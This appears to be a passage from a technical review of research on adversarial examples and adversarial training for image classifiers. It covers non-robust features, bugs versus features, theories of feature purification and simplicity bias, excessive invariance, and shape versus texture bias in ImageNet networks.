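Later tests found even less robustness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment and tested the result with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. Accuracy at ε = 0.5 was about 19%, or 8% when they left out the usual random flips and crops during training. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, used ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 8/255. Their adversarially trained network had 62% accuracy, and the one trained on the robust dataset had 2%.

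To explain the gap, Crawford and colleagues ran the rewriting procedure again, this time matching representations in the network trained on the robust dataset. The new images looked like their starting images, just as in the non-robust dataset. The network had apparently learned non-robust features, even though its training images came from a robust network. The researchers suggest that robust features are partly made of non-robust ones, so a standard network can still learn the non-robust parts from the images. Adversarial training penalises reliance on those parts at every step, which a fixed set of images can't do.

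### A dataset that looks mislabelled

The other main experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image, by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, to make a standard network assign it a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. A person sees an almost unchanged photograph with the wrong label.

The wrong class is random in one version and always the next class in the list in the other, so every cat in the second version is labeled "deer". New networks were trained on these images in the standard way, then tested on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. Restricted ImageNet, the other dataset here, groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs and birds.

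| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted labels (cats labelled "deer") | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result with shifted labels is more surprising because the visible features also predict those labels. A network that relied on visible features, for example by labeling everything that looks like a cat as a deer, would do well in training but get nearly every test image wrong. The new network gave the correct label to 43.7% of test images and the shifted label to only 16.2%, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible features.

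The pattern reversed when Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network. The new network gave the correct label to 5.8% of test images and the shifted label to 65.5%. Perturbations of this size mostly can't flip the features a robust network uses, so the visible content was almost all the new network could learn from.

The shifted labels also address mixtures like Goh's. An attack on such a mixture changes only its useless part. The useful part would still match the original class, so the new network would learn to associate it with the wrong label.

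The perturbations from an ordinary attack therefore contain patterns that predict the class of unmodified photographs, and standard training can learn them even when visible features also fit the labels. The experiment does not measure how much of a normal network's 95% accuracy depends on these patterns. In ordinary training, both kinds of feature usually predict the same label, and a network can use both.

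Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other architectures on the shifted-label images made with a single network. The architectures that learned best from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

Nakkiran points out that the result implies an attack on training data. Someone who can imperceptibly alter every training image could train the network to give shifted answers on 43.7% of new images, even if all the training labels are correct.

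### Leaked features and copied mistakes

Some of the accuracy with random labels comes from robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack shifts the feature slightly towards the new label, and a network can learn from the small correlation this creates. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on ten robust features alone and tested it on ordinary images. It reached 23.5% accuracy with the random labels but only 6.8% with the shifted ones, which is worse than guessing. The experiment with shifted labels is therefore better evidence that networks can learn useful non-robust features.

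A network can also learn from wrongly labeled images that haven't been perturbed. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label the training images. Wallace kept only the 18,768 images it mislabeled, with their wrong labels. A new network trained on these alone reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace concludes that this result and the one with perturbations are both cases of distillation, in which a new model trains on an older model's answers and recovers what the older one learned.

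In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that feature distillation is what they had proposed. If the first network calls a horse on grass a frog, it may have learned to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs. The new network could not do well on ordinary photographs if the features it learned were useless for classifying them.

I think the reply succeeds for shifted labels in particular.

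The wrong labels there depend only on an image's true class, so anything the new network learns about the old one must come from the perturbations.

### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran showed that other adversarial examples carry no useful feature at all. The method attacks one network, f, while keeping ten others right. The ten have the same architecture and training data as f but started from different random weights. For an image x with true class y and target class t, the attack minimises

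L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

An ordinary attack that makes a network classify a dog as a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. The extra term discourages such changes, since they would mislead the other ten networks too.

With ℓ2 perturbations, these attacks fooled the target network 99.3% of the time but produced the same wrong answer in a newly trained network 1.7% of the time. An ordinary attack produced the same wrong answer in the new network 82.5% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The new network gave the correct label to 2.8% of ordinary test images and the shifted label to 70.8%. With ordinary attacks of the same size, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%.

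Nakkiran also constructed a task that has no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. Every image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. A deep network changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01, once it had been trained to fit nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. The same network had been robust after one pass through the data, so memorising the wrong labels made it fragile.

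Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs. They claim that fixing the bugs would not remove the vulnerability, because useful non-robust features would remain.

### Non-robust features under other learning methods

Li and colleagues doubted that patterns resembling noise should be called "features", even if they predict labels. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust datasets with three methods that use no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent altered copies of the same image similarly, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion models learn to remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the labels from each network's representations, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original images.

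On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all methods, including ordinary supervised training, was 0.79 for the robust dataset and 0.31 for the non-robust one. Adversarial examples transferred poorly between learning methods but well between architectures trained with labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one learning method.

Their additional experiments suggest that other methods have such shortcuts too. When they made a non-robust dataset from a contrastive network, contrastive learning reached 60% accuracy on it and supervised learning only 19%. This result limits what "useful" means in the 2019 paper but does not contradict the paper's findings, because Ilyas and colleagues had tested only supervised classifiers.

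### Telling bugs from features

Nakkiran's results did not show how often ordinary attacks exploit bugs. Crawford and colleagues estimated this by checking whether a perturbation also affects four other networks, trained in the same way from different random weights. They measured how much the average of the four networks' outputs changed from the original image to the altered one, then divided this by the typical difference between two clean images from the classes concerned. A score near 1 means the perturbation changed the average output as much as a real change of class would, while a score near 0 means it exploited a peculiarity of one network.

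If attacks scoring below 0.1 count as bugs, 64% of successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network were bugs at an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255. The share fell to 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. For an adversarially trained network, it was 37% at 8/255 and 3.5% at 32/255. Bugs are most common among small perturbations, while larger attacks mainly exploit features that the networks share. The cutoff is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect most cases to lie on a continuum between bug and feature. A blind spot common to all five networks would also count as a feature by this measure.

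They then measured the smallest perturbation that changes the shared features enough to fool a network. Its average ℓ2 size was 0.38 for a standard CIFAR-10 network and 1.61 for an adversarially trained one. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the increase was smaller, from 0.65 to 1.03.

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains against small worst-case changes to the network's weights instead of its inputs. It raised accuracy under the weakest attack from 66.5% to 79.1% and made bugs much rarer, but the perturbation needed to change the shared features stayed at 0.38. A network can become somewhat more robust while its features stay about as fragile as before. Adversarial training made bugs harder to exploit and also changed the features, which is evidence against the view that it only blocks attacks without changing what the network learns.

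### How much of the 2019 claim stands

Standard networks learn imperceptible patterns that predict the labels of new images, and ordinary attacks exploit these patterns. Crawford and colleagues confirmed this central finding by repeating the experiments with mislabelled images. They got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. With perturbations designed to exploit only bugs, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, respectively.

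Nakkiran's examples show that the "not bugs" in the paper's title is too strong. The robust dataset is also weaker evidence than it first appeared, because networks trained on it recover non-robust features and lose nearly all their accuracy under larger attacks.

It is less clear what the non-robust features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, and an attack can change one feature a lot by slightly activating many others. On this account, the perturbations work as training data because they contain combinations of useful features, not because each invisible pattern is itself a feature. Their experiments on small artificial networks support a causal link between overlap and fragility, but they had only indirect measurements for a real image network.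 Another account, supported by synthetic data, attributes fragility to small mixtures in a network's weights.

### Non-robust features on ordinary and corrupted images

Removing non-robust features lowers accuracy on ordinary images, as expected if those features predict labels. But they also cause some errors on these images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard and an adversarially trained network on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The standard network was right and the adversarially trained one wrong on 10.0% of them, and the reverse was true on 4.3%.

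Zhang and colleagues attribute the second group to fine patterns that mislead the standard network. After they removed fine detail from those photographs, the network classified 31.8% correctly. Any change should produce some recovery, because they had selected photographs that the network always got wrong. Cropping 2% at the edges removed about a third of the photographs from this group, but others replaced them, so the group's size hardly changed.

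The balance between robust and non-robust features can differ for other kinds of images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with random wrong labels on five sets of medical images. On tissue slides with nine classes, a network trained on the apparently mislabelled images reached 59% accuracy, against 11% for guessing, although some of this could be leakage from robust features. None of the networks trained this way exceeded 0.04% accuracy under attack.

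They also compared standard and adversarial training on test images with corruptions such as blur, noise and JPEG compression.

| Medical images | Training | Ordinary test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Standard | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Standard | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

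Adversarial training did better on corrupted images in four of the five datasets, all except the chest X-rays for pneumonia. The test favours adversarial training because many of these corruptions damage fine detail, where non-robust features tend to be. Mouton and colleagues did not test images from independent sources, and they note that training on corrupted images might have narrowed the gap.

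## Synthetic data where the change in learned features can be traced

Researchers choose the features in synthetic data themselves, so they can look for each one in the trained weights, or scramble it and see whether accuracy falls, whereas with photographs they have to infer which features a network uses. The effect of adversarial training depends heavily on how they construct the data. It may clean up the features a network already has, switch the network to different ones, fail to teach it a feature it needs, or make it discard the feature that defines the label.

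### Faint mixtures in each neuron

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, use sparse-coding data, where each input combines a few features from a large dictionary:

x = Mz + ξ

The columns of M are the d features, which are all at right angles to each other. The vector z gives the strength of each feature in the input. Only about k of its entries are non-zero, where k is much smaller than d, and these have sizes between 1/√k and 1. The noise ξ can be longer than the signal. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z. The weights w*ⱼ are of similar size, so no single feature decides the label.

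The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the input and outputs zero unless the sum passes a threshold, which filters out noise. Ideally, each neuron would respond to exactly one feature. Standard training comes close to this. The random starting weights slightly favour one feature in some neurons, and that feature grows until it dominates. Leaving out constants, such a neuron ends up with the weights

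w ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) · Σ w*ᵢMᵢ

where Mⱼ is the main feature and the sum runs over all the others. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second term a dense mixture.

The mixture comes from gradient descent, which moves the weights at each step towards whatever correlates with the label. The label depends on all the features together, so their weighted sum always correlates with it a little, and every neuron picks up some of that sum, even one that starts as a pure feature. Standard training leaves the mixture in place because an ordinary input contains few of the features and hardly overlaps with it.

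A rough calculation shows why the mixture matters. Suppose there are a million features, each with its own neuron, and every input contains 400 of them at strength 0.05 with random signs. The input then has length 1, and the network's output typically has a magnitude of about 1. The mixture changes a neuron's weighted sum by about 0.0004, compared with 0.05 from the main feature.

Now an adversary shifts all million features by 0.00002 against the label. The change has a length of only 0.02, but every part of the mixture pushes the same way, so each neuron's sum moves by 0.008. That is too little to activate an idle neuron, but it adds up to 3.2 across the 400 active neurons, enough to flip nearly every answer. Without the mixture, the best attack of the same length shifts the 400 active features by 0.001 each and moves the output by only 0.4, so most answers stay the same.

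Adversarial training uses inputs that overlap strongly with the mixture, so gradient descent now shrinks the mixture. By the theorem, the network becomes almost perfectly accurate against any ℓ2 perturbation up to a certain size, even if the adversary in training takes only one gradient step. Adversarial training changes the weights by a fraction that approaches zero as d grows. After standard training, the network has almost no accuracy against perturbations of a similar size, even with unlimited data and weight decay, so overfitting is not the cause. Both networks classify the original data almost perfectly, so the fragility comes from the inductive bias of gradient descent.

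Unlike in Gorton and Lewis's account, the cause is not a shortage of dimensions, since these data have as many dimensions as features.

To simplify, the proof assumes that the entries of z are independent and symmetric around zero, that the output weights stay fixed, and that the thresholds rise on a set schedule instead of being learned. It also assumes that adversarial training starts from a network that has already had standard training. This last assumption seems harmless in practice. A ResNet-34 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 reached 42.3% robust accuracy from random weights and 42.2% from weights produced by standard training. The threshold in each neuron, however, is essential. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that linear classifiers and low-degree polynomials do no better than chance under attack on data of this kind.

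They also looked for purification in real networks. In one experiment, they froze the early layers of a ResNet-34 at adversarially trained weights and reset the later layers to random weights. They trained the later layers normally, then adversarially, and compared the first unfrozen layer before and after the adversarial stage. Most of its neurons kept roughly the same direction, although the network's robust accuracy rose from 0% to more than 42%. Images generated to excite single neurons also looked cleaner after the adversarial stage. For example, an image that had shown a car mixed with other patterns now showed mainly the car.

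This supports the theory, but the weights changed little partly because of when training stopped. The researchers ended the adversarial stage as soon as accuracy matched that of an earlier adversarially trained network, because longer training might change individual neurons too much or even make them swap roles.

### Data with separate robust and non-robust features

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that adversarial training mostly purifies the features that standard training has found, and neither learns new robust features nor removes existing non-robust ones. A later theory with different data, in Li and Li's *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024), reaches a different conclusion. Li and Li divide each input into patches and give every class a robust feature that is strong but appears in few patches (like a cat's ears) and a non-robust feature that is weak but appears in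 many (like a faint texture).

They prove that standard training of a two-layer convolutional network learns mainly the non-robust features. Adversarial training suppresses these and strengthens the robust ones.

This happens because the robust and non-robust features grow at different rates early in training. When a neuron's input is small, its output in this network is proportional to the cube of that input. The gradient towards a feature therefore grows with the sum of its cubed strengths over the patches. Suppose the robust feature appears in one patch at strength 3 and the non-robust feature in a hundred patches at strength 1. The sums are 27 and 100, so the non-robust feature grows faster. If an adversary lowers every strength by 1, the sums become 8 and 0, so the robust feature grows faster.

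The two theories are compatible because they assume different data. In the sparse-coding data, every feature is needed for the label, and the fragility comes from how neurons combine them. In the patch data, either feature is enough, so the network can drop one. Li and Li report experiments on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and house numbers that agree with their theory. Real networks may both combine features in fragile ways and drop some features.

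### An abrupt switch between features

When either of two features is enough to predict the label, the one a network relies on can change suddenly. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) uses constructed inputs with 100 dimensions, two of which each predict the label perfectly. The first has the value a for one class and −a for the other, so a single cut at zero separates the classes. Along the second, the classes alternate at intervals of 10, so separating them takes eleven cuts. The other 98 dimensions are noise.

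They trained a deep fully connected network on versions of these data with different values of a. When a was below 0.2, the network almost ignored the first dimension and learned the alternating pattern. Above 0.5, it used only the first dimension. Test accuracy was 100% in every case, and different random starting weights gave the same result. (The paper writes ε for a, but it is the size of a feature and not an adversary's limit.)

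This switch makes the network much less robust. The alternating pattern keeps every point 5 away from the nearest boundary, while a network that uses the first dimension at a = 0.5 leaves them only 0.5 away. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training tends toward solutions in which a straight line can connect examples of the same class without crossing a boundary.

An adversary that moved the training inputs by 0.4 towards the cut could reduce a from 0.55 to 0.15, where the network learns the alternating pattern. This is an inference, because the researchers did not run adversarial training on these data, but they found a related effect on CIFAR-10. The perturbations during adversarial training were mostly broad, low-frequency patterns, but the size of the change needed to fool the network grew most for fine, high-frequency ones.

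The standard network had relied on those fine patterns, and its accuracy fell to 27% when the researchers removed the high frequencies from the images. Adversarial training thus made the network stop using features that the adversary had barely changed. This is hard to explain if adversarial training only blocks the attacks used during training.

In another experiment, which had a much more local effect, they added adversarial perturbations to 100 CIFAR-10 training photographs and trained an existing network a little further. Fooling the network on those 100 photographs then took much larger perturbations, but the size needed on 1,000 unaltered photographs changed far less. A few altered examples can therefore change a network's answers near those examples without changing what it relies on elsewhere.

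### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple solutions. It measures a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to classify with it. A linear feature needs one piece. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands along a line, so the boundary needs four pieces, and a 7-slab feature needs six.

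The experiments tested which features a network used by replacing a feature's values with values from randomly chosen examples. With one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, each a perfect predictor, scrambling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect. Networks used only the linear feature even when it was right 95% of the time and the other features, which were 7-slab, were always right. Their test accuracy was then about 95%.

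Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general definition and analysis for such networks.

To test adversarial training, Shah and colleagues used ten 5-slab features with small gaps between the bands and ten 7-slab features with gaps three times as large. A network that used only the 5-slabs could resist ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.30, while one that used all twenty features could resist up to 0.62.

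Networks with 1,000 neurons per layer reached 100% clean and robust accuracy using only the 5-slabs when the adversary's limit was 0.25 or less. Scrambling the 7-slabs changed nothing, while scrambling the 5-slabs reduced accuracy to 50%. With a limit of 0.30 or more, robustness also required the 7-slabs, but training left the networks at chance, and wider networks did no better.

Adversarial training fails for different reasons below and above 0.30. Below 0.30, a network that combines several simple features already satisfies the adversarial objective, so nothing pushes it towards the complex ones. Above 0.30, the objective favours the complex features, but gradient descent doesn't find the solution, even though the networks were large enough to represent it and standard training could learn the 7-slabs from the same number of examples.

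In a second test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and a CIFAR-10 car or truck below. Each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle, so either was enough to determine the label. The ℓ∞ adversary could change each pixel by up to 0.3.

| Network | Standard training: clean accuracy | Standard training: robust accuracy | Adversarial training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy |
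|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 100% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| ResNet50 | 100% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 98.2% |

Shah and colleagues report that the robust networks still used only the digit, but their table seems to contain a labelling error. It gives an accuracy of about 50% with the vehicles scrambled, which would mean that the networks needed the vehicles. Elsewhere in the paper, scrambling the vehicles has no effect on the same architectures after standard training, and scrambling the digits reduces their accuracy to chance. The 50% figures probably belong to scrambled digits, which would support the researchers' conclusion.

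Even so, I think this test is weaker evidence about simplicity bias than the one with slabs. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.3 is common for digits but about ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. An adversary that strong can ruin the vehicle but not the digit, so ignoring the vehicle is a sensible way to meet the objective.

Both tests matter for the safety argument because unwanted features are often simpler than intended ones. Shah and colleagues give the example of telling white swans from bears by colour, which fails for polar bears. Their adversaries could alter both simple and complex features. An adversary that could reverse only the simple ones would test the argument more closely, but Shah and colleagues did not try this.

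They did find that the starting point matters. When they continued standard training of a network that already used 7-slabs on data with an added linear feature, it came to use both. Learning the complex features first therefore reduced the bias but did not remove it.

### Excessive invariance

The robust digit classifiers that kept the original label on images that people read as a different digit are an example of excessive invariance. Networks trained without an adversary can also ignore changes that matter. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that they could change the class-specific content of almost any digit or ImageNet photograph without changing a network's hidden activations. They attributed this invariance to the standard loss function. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*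 (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) argued that robustness to norm-bounded perturbations can make the problem worse.

One example is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. This step removes most small changes, so the classifier is very robust to ℓ∞ attacks. But it also removes strokes drawn in dark grey, so a picture of a 1 and a picture that people read as a 4 can become identical before the network classifies them.

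Another example shows that tests against ordinary attacks can miss such errors. A classifier has to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, which have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. It measures each point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the dimensions, and it still gets nearly every test point right. Moving a point from the inner sphere to the outer one through the ignored dimensions changes the true label but not the classifier's answer. Ordinary attacks, which keep the true label and try to change the answer, find no errors on the inner sphere.

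Tramèr and colleagues constructed a task in which adversarial training encourages a model to discard the core feature. That feature, x₁, is always +½ or −½, and its sign is the true label. A second feature, x₂, is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in general. However, the dataset excludes unusual inputs, and in the remaining data x₂ nearly always matches the label. The table gives the accuracy of each feature, assuming that x₂ matches the label 95% of the time in the dataset and 50.5% outside it. It omits the small amount of label noise in the full construction.

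| Feature used | Dataset, no attack | ℓ∞ adversary, ε = 0.4 | ℓ∞ adversary, ε = 0.6 | Outside the dataset, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (core) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| x₂ (spurious) | 95% | 95% | 95% | 50.5% |

With a limit of 0.4, x₁ is the better choice. With a limit of 0.6, the adversary can reverse x₁, but the objective still counts the original label as correct. A model then does best by using x₂, scoring 95% on both ordinary and altered test data from the same source. Its failure appears only when the data shift or someone checks the altered inputs against their true labels.

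A network can fit a real dataset while ignoring changes that alter the correct label, because the dataset lacks the inputs that would expose the mistake. The standard handwritten digits, for example, are centred and straightened, and few have shapes between one digit and another, so a network can fit them without responding to changes that turn a 3 into a 5.

On those digits, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with ℓ∞ limits from 0 to 0.4. The larger the limit, the less often the networks agreed with people about digits whose label had changed. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended network. The effect extended beyond the training limit, and networks trained at 0.2 did worse than undefended ones on label-changing alterations of 0.3 or more. Robustness did not extend in the same way, and a network trained at 0.3 had very little at 0.4. A small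 limit therefore reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

In the constructed task, the remedy is to randomise x₂ in the training data, which removes its correlation with the label. This requires knowing in advance that x₂ is irrelevant.

A suitable limit is harder to choose for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of ℓ2 size 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible, so no limit on ℓ2 size can allow the noise and exclude the pineapple. In 2020 they expected this problem to become visible on complex images once networks could resist larger perturbations.

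## Shape, texture and internal representations in ImageNet networks

ImageNet is a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. To test which features networks trained on it rely on, researchers often compare shape with texture. Shape is an object's outline and the arrangement of its parts, and texture is the local pattern of its surface, such as fur or bark. People recognise objects mainly by shape, so if adversarial training moved networks from texture to shape, this would support the hope that it makes them use the features people use.

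### The cue-conflict test

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues published the cue-conflict test, which measures whether a network classifies images by shape or by texture. A typical image shows the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin, so a network relying on shape would classify it as a cat rather than an elephant. The researchers found that standard ImageNet networks rely mostly on texture.

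Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, ran the test on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They trained each network against ℓ2 changes of size up to 3 and compared it with a standard version. The test has 1,200 images with conflicting cues, from 16 everyday categories. ImageNet's classes are narrower than these categories, so they averaged the network's probabilities over all the classes in each category and took the category with the highest average as its answer.

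Adversarial training raised the share of shape answers from 26% to 65% for AlexNet, from 25% to 66% for GoogLeNet and from 22% to 70% for ResNet-50.

Chen and colleagues calculated these percentages using only the images where the network's answer matched one of the two cues, which were 669 to 877 of the 1,200, depending on the network. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) counted every image and found that a standard ResNet-50 gave the shape answer 17% of the time and an adversarially trained one 44%, compared with 78% for people. Adversarial training switched the network from favouring texture to favouring shape, but the network still often failed to recognise the shape.

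### Photographs with one cue removed

The cue-conflict test shows which cue a network relies on when both are present. Chen and colleagues altered ordinary photographs to test how well the networks classify images with only one. They cut some into 4, 16 or 64 patches and shuffled the patches, which destroys the shape but keeps much of the texture. To remove texture, they gave photographs a random artistic style, reduced them to pure black and white, or filled in the object's silhouette. They also used a standard set of 15 corruptions, such as added noise, which can damage both cues.

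The table gives each architecture's accuracy with standard training, then with adversarial training. It covers only photographs that both versions classified correctly before the alteration. This matters because adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76% to 58%.

| Altered photographs | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled patches | 34.6% → 16.9% | 49.7% → 31.2% | 58.0% → 34.5% |
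| Random style | 6.3% → 9.1% | 13.7% → 12.5% | 10.7% → 15.6% |
| Black and white | 20.1% → 35.3% | 43.5% → 44.6% | 17.0% → 53.9% |
| Silhouettes | 7.7% → 9.3% | 10.2% → 24.1% | 4.0% → 22.3% |
| Corruptions | 35.1% → 44.9% | 58.3% → 38.8% | 56.9% → 48.8% |

Shuffling the patches hurt all three adversarially trained networks much more than the standard ones, which is good evidence that they depend more on shape. The gains on images without texture are less even. ResNet-50 improved greatly on black-and-white images, but GoogLeNet improved by only one percentage point. Chen and colleagues write that the robust networks did better on all three texture-free sets, but in their results GoogLeNet did slightly worse on stylised images. They also say the robust networks did no better than the standard ones on corrupted images, although AlexNet gained ten points.

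Adversarial training makes networks depend more on shape, but it does not make them good at recognising objects from shape alone. Even the best network recognised only 24% of the silhouettes.

Researchers also dispute whether standard ImageNet networks are biased towards texture. Cue-conflict tests make a network choose between shape and texture in an artificial picture, which may not show what it uses in an ordinary one. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and tested both people and networks. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. If so, the change in the cue-conflict results may partly reflect a shift from using small shapes to using larger ones. Shuffling the patches would also disrupt those larger shapes.

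### Smoother filters and simpler detectors

Chen and colleagues then looked for the change inside the networks. Each filter in a convolutional network produces a map of where its pattern occurs in the image, and they treated a filter and its map as one neuron.

They measured a filter's roughness by its total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights. With adversarial training, the average fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet. A smooth filter averages over neighbouring pixels, so fine noise largely cancels out. When they added noise to photographs, the first-layer maps of the adversarially trained AlexNet stayed about as smooth as before, while those of the standard AlexNet became rougher. But ResNet-50 had the largest increase in shape answers even though its average roughness rose slightly, from 18.4 to 20.0, so smoother filters can't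 fully explain the change.

Chen and colleagues used Network Dissection to find out what individual neurons detect. The method compares the parts of images where a neuron responds with outlines that people drew of about 1,400 concepts, and labels the neuron with the concept that overlaps most. In GoogLeNet, adversarial training doubled the number of colour detectors and raised the number of texture detectors by a third. Object detectors fell by 20% and detectors for parts of objects by 26%. The objects that neurons detected also became simpler. The adversarially trained AlexNet had 30 fewer neurons for dogs and 13 fewer for cats than the standard one, but 40 more for sky.

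Networks that classify by shape have more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, which seems odd. One neuron in the standard AlexNet helps to explain this. Network Dissection labels it as a detector of the texture "spiralled", but it responds to circular patterns in general, including car wheels and clocks. When Chen and colleagues switched it off, the network's classification changed for 22 cue-conflict images that it had classified by texture and 18 that it had classified by shape. A detector for curves can help to recognise both a curly surface and the outline of a clock. A network can therefore be biased towards shape because of how it combines such neurons, even if no single neuron has that bias.

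Chen and colleagues repeated this test for every neuron. In the standard AlexNet, switching off a texture detector changed nearly twice as many texture answers as shape answers. In the adversarially trained version, the numbers were about equal, and they conclude that its neurons are generalists. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the standard AlexNet gave nearly three times as many texture answers as shape answers to begin with, so switching off a neuron that mattered equally to both would also change more texture answers.

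A ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images, with no adversary, provides better support. It gave the shape answer 81% of the time, and it too had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object detectors than a standard network. Further training on ordinary photographs reversed both changes, and the network went back to giving the texture answer 80% of the time. Simple detectors therefore accompany a preference for shape even without adversarial training, and that preference may not survive later training on ordinary data.

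These results only partly fit Allen-Zhu and Li's theory that adversarial training mostly cleans up features a network already has. Neurons in the robust AlexNet did respond to fewer concepts, about 22 on average instead of 26. But the change from detecting dogs to detecting sky seems to go beyond cleaning up existing features. Chen and colleagues trained their robust networks separately from the standard ones, so they could not track how a single neuron changed.

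### Human-like behaviour on other images

If adversarial training made networks see more like people, they should also do better on other images that people find easy. Gavrikov and colleagues tested this on 17 sets of altered images that people had also classified, including the cue-conflict images. The table shows some of the results for ResNet-50, again trained against ℓ2 changes of size up to 3.

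| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict (shape answers) | 17.4% | 44.0% | 77.6% |
| Silhouettes | 48.1% | 60.6% | 75.3% |
| Stylised images | 34.4% | 41.8% | 47.1% |
| Edge drawings | 23.8% | 25.6% | 87.1% |
| Sketches | 61.3% | 59.4% | 91.6% |
| Changed contrast | 83.6% | 32.1% | 66.1% |
| Rotated images | 73.9% | 63.8% | 84.5% |
| Uniform noise | 38.0% | 26.1% | 55.4% |

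The gains in the first three rows come with losses elsewhere, and average accuracy over all the tests changed little, from 54.5% to 53.0%. The result for edge drawings is surprising for a network that supposedly relies on shape, because these drawings contain little else. Changes in contrast hardly affect the standard network, which does better than people on them, but the adversarially trained network does far worse than people.

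Gavrikov and colleagues found much the same pattern with ℓ∞ adversaries and with transformers. The largest transformer reached 49% on the cue-conflict images after adversarial training, the best result of any network they tested.

They explain the pattern by spatial frequency. Textures consist largely of high frequencies, while an object's overall shape depends on low ones. Adversarial training moves a network away from fine patterns, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, and towards coarse ones. Cue-conflict images contain about the same mix of frequencies as ordinary photographs, so the network can apply what it has learned about coarse patterns. Images with changed contrast or added noise have a different mix. Adversarial training supplies more examples with the original mix, which may make the network worse at handling others.

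They acknowledge that this does not explain everything. On stylised images, for instance, convolutional networks improved, but a small transformer fell from 58% to 49%.

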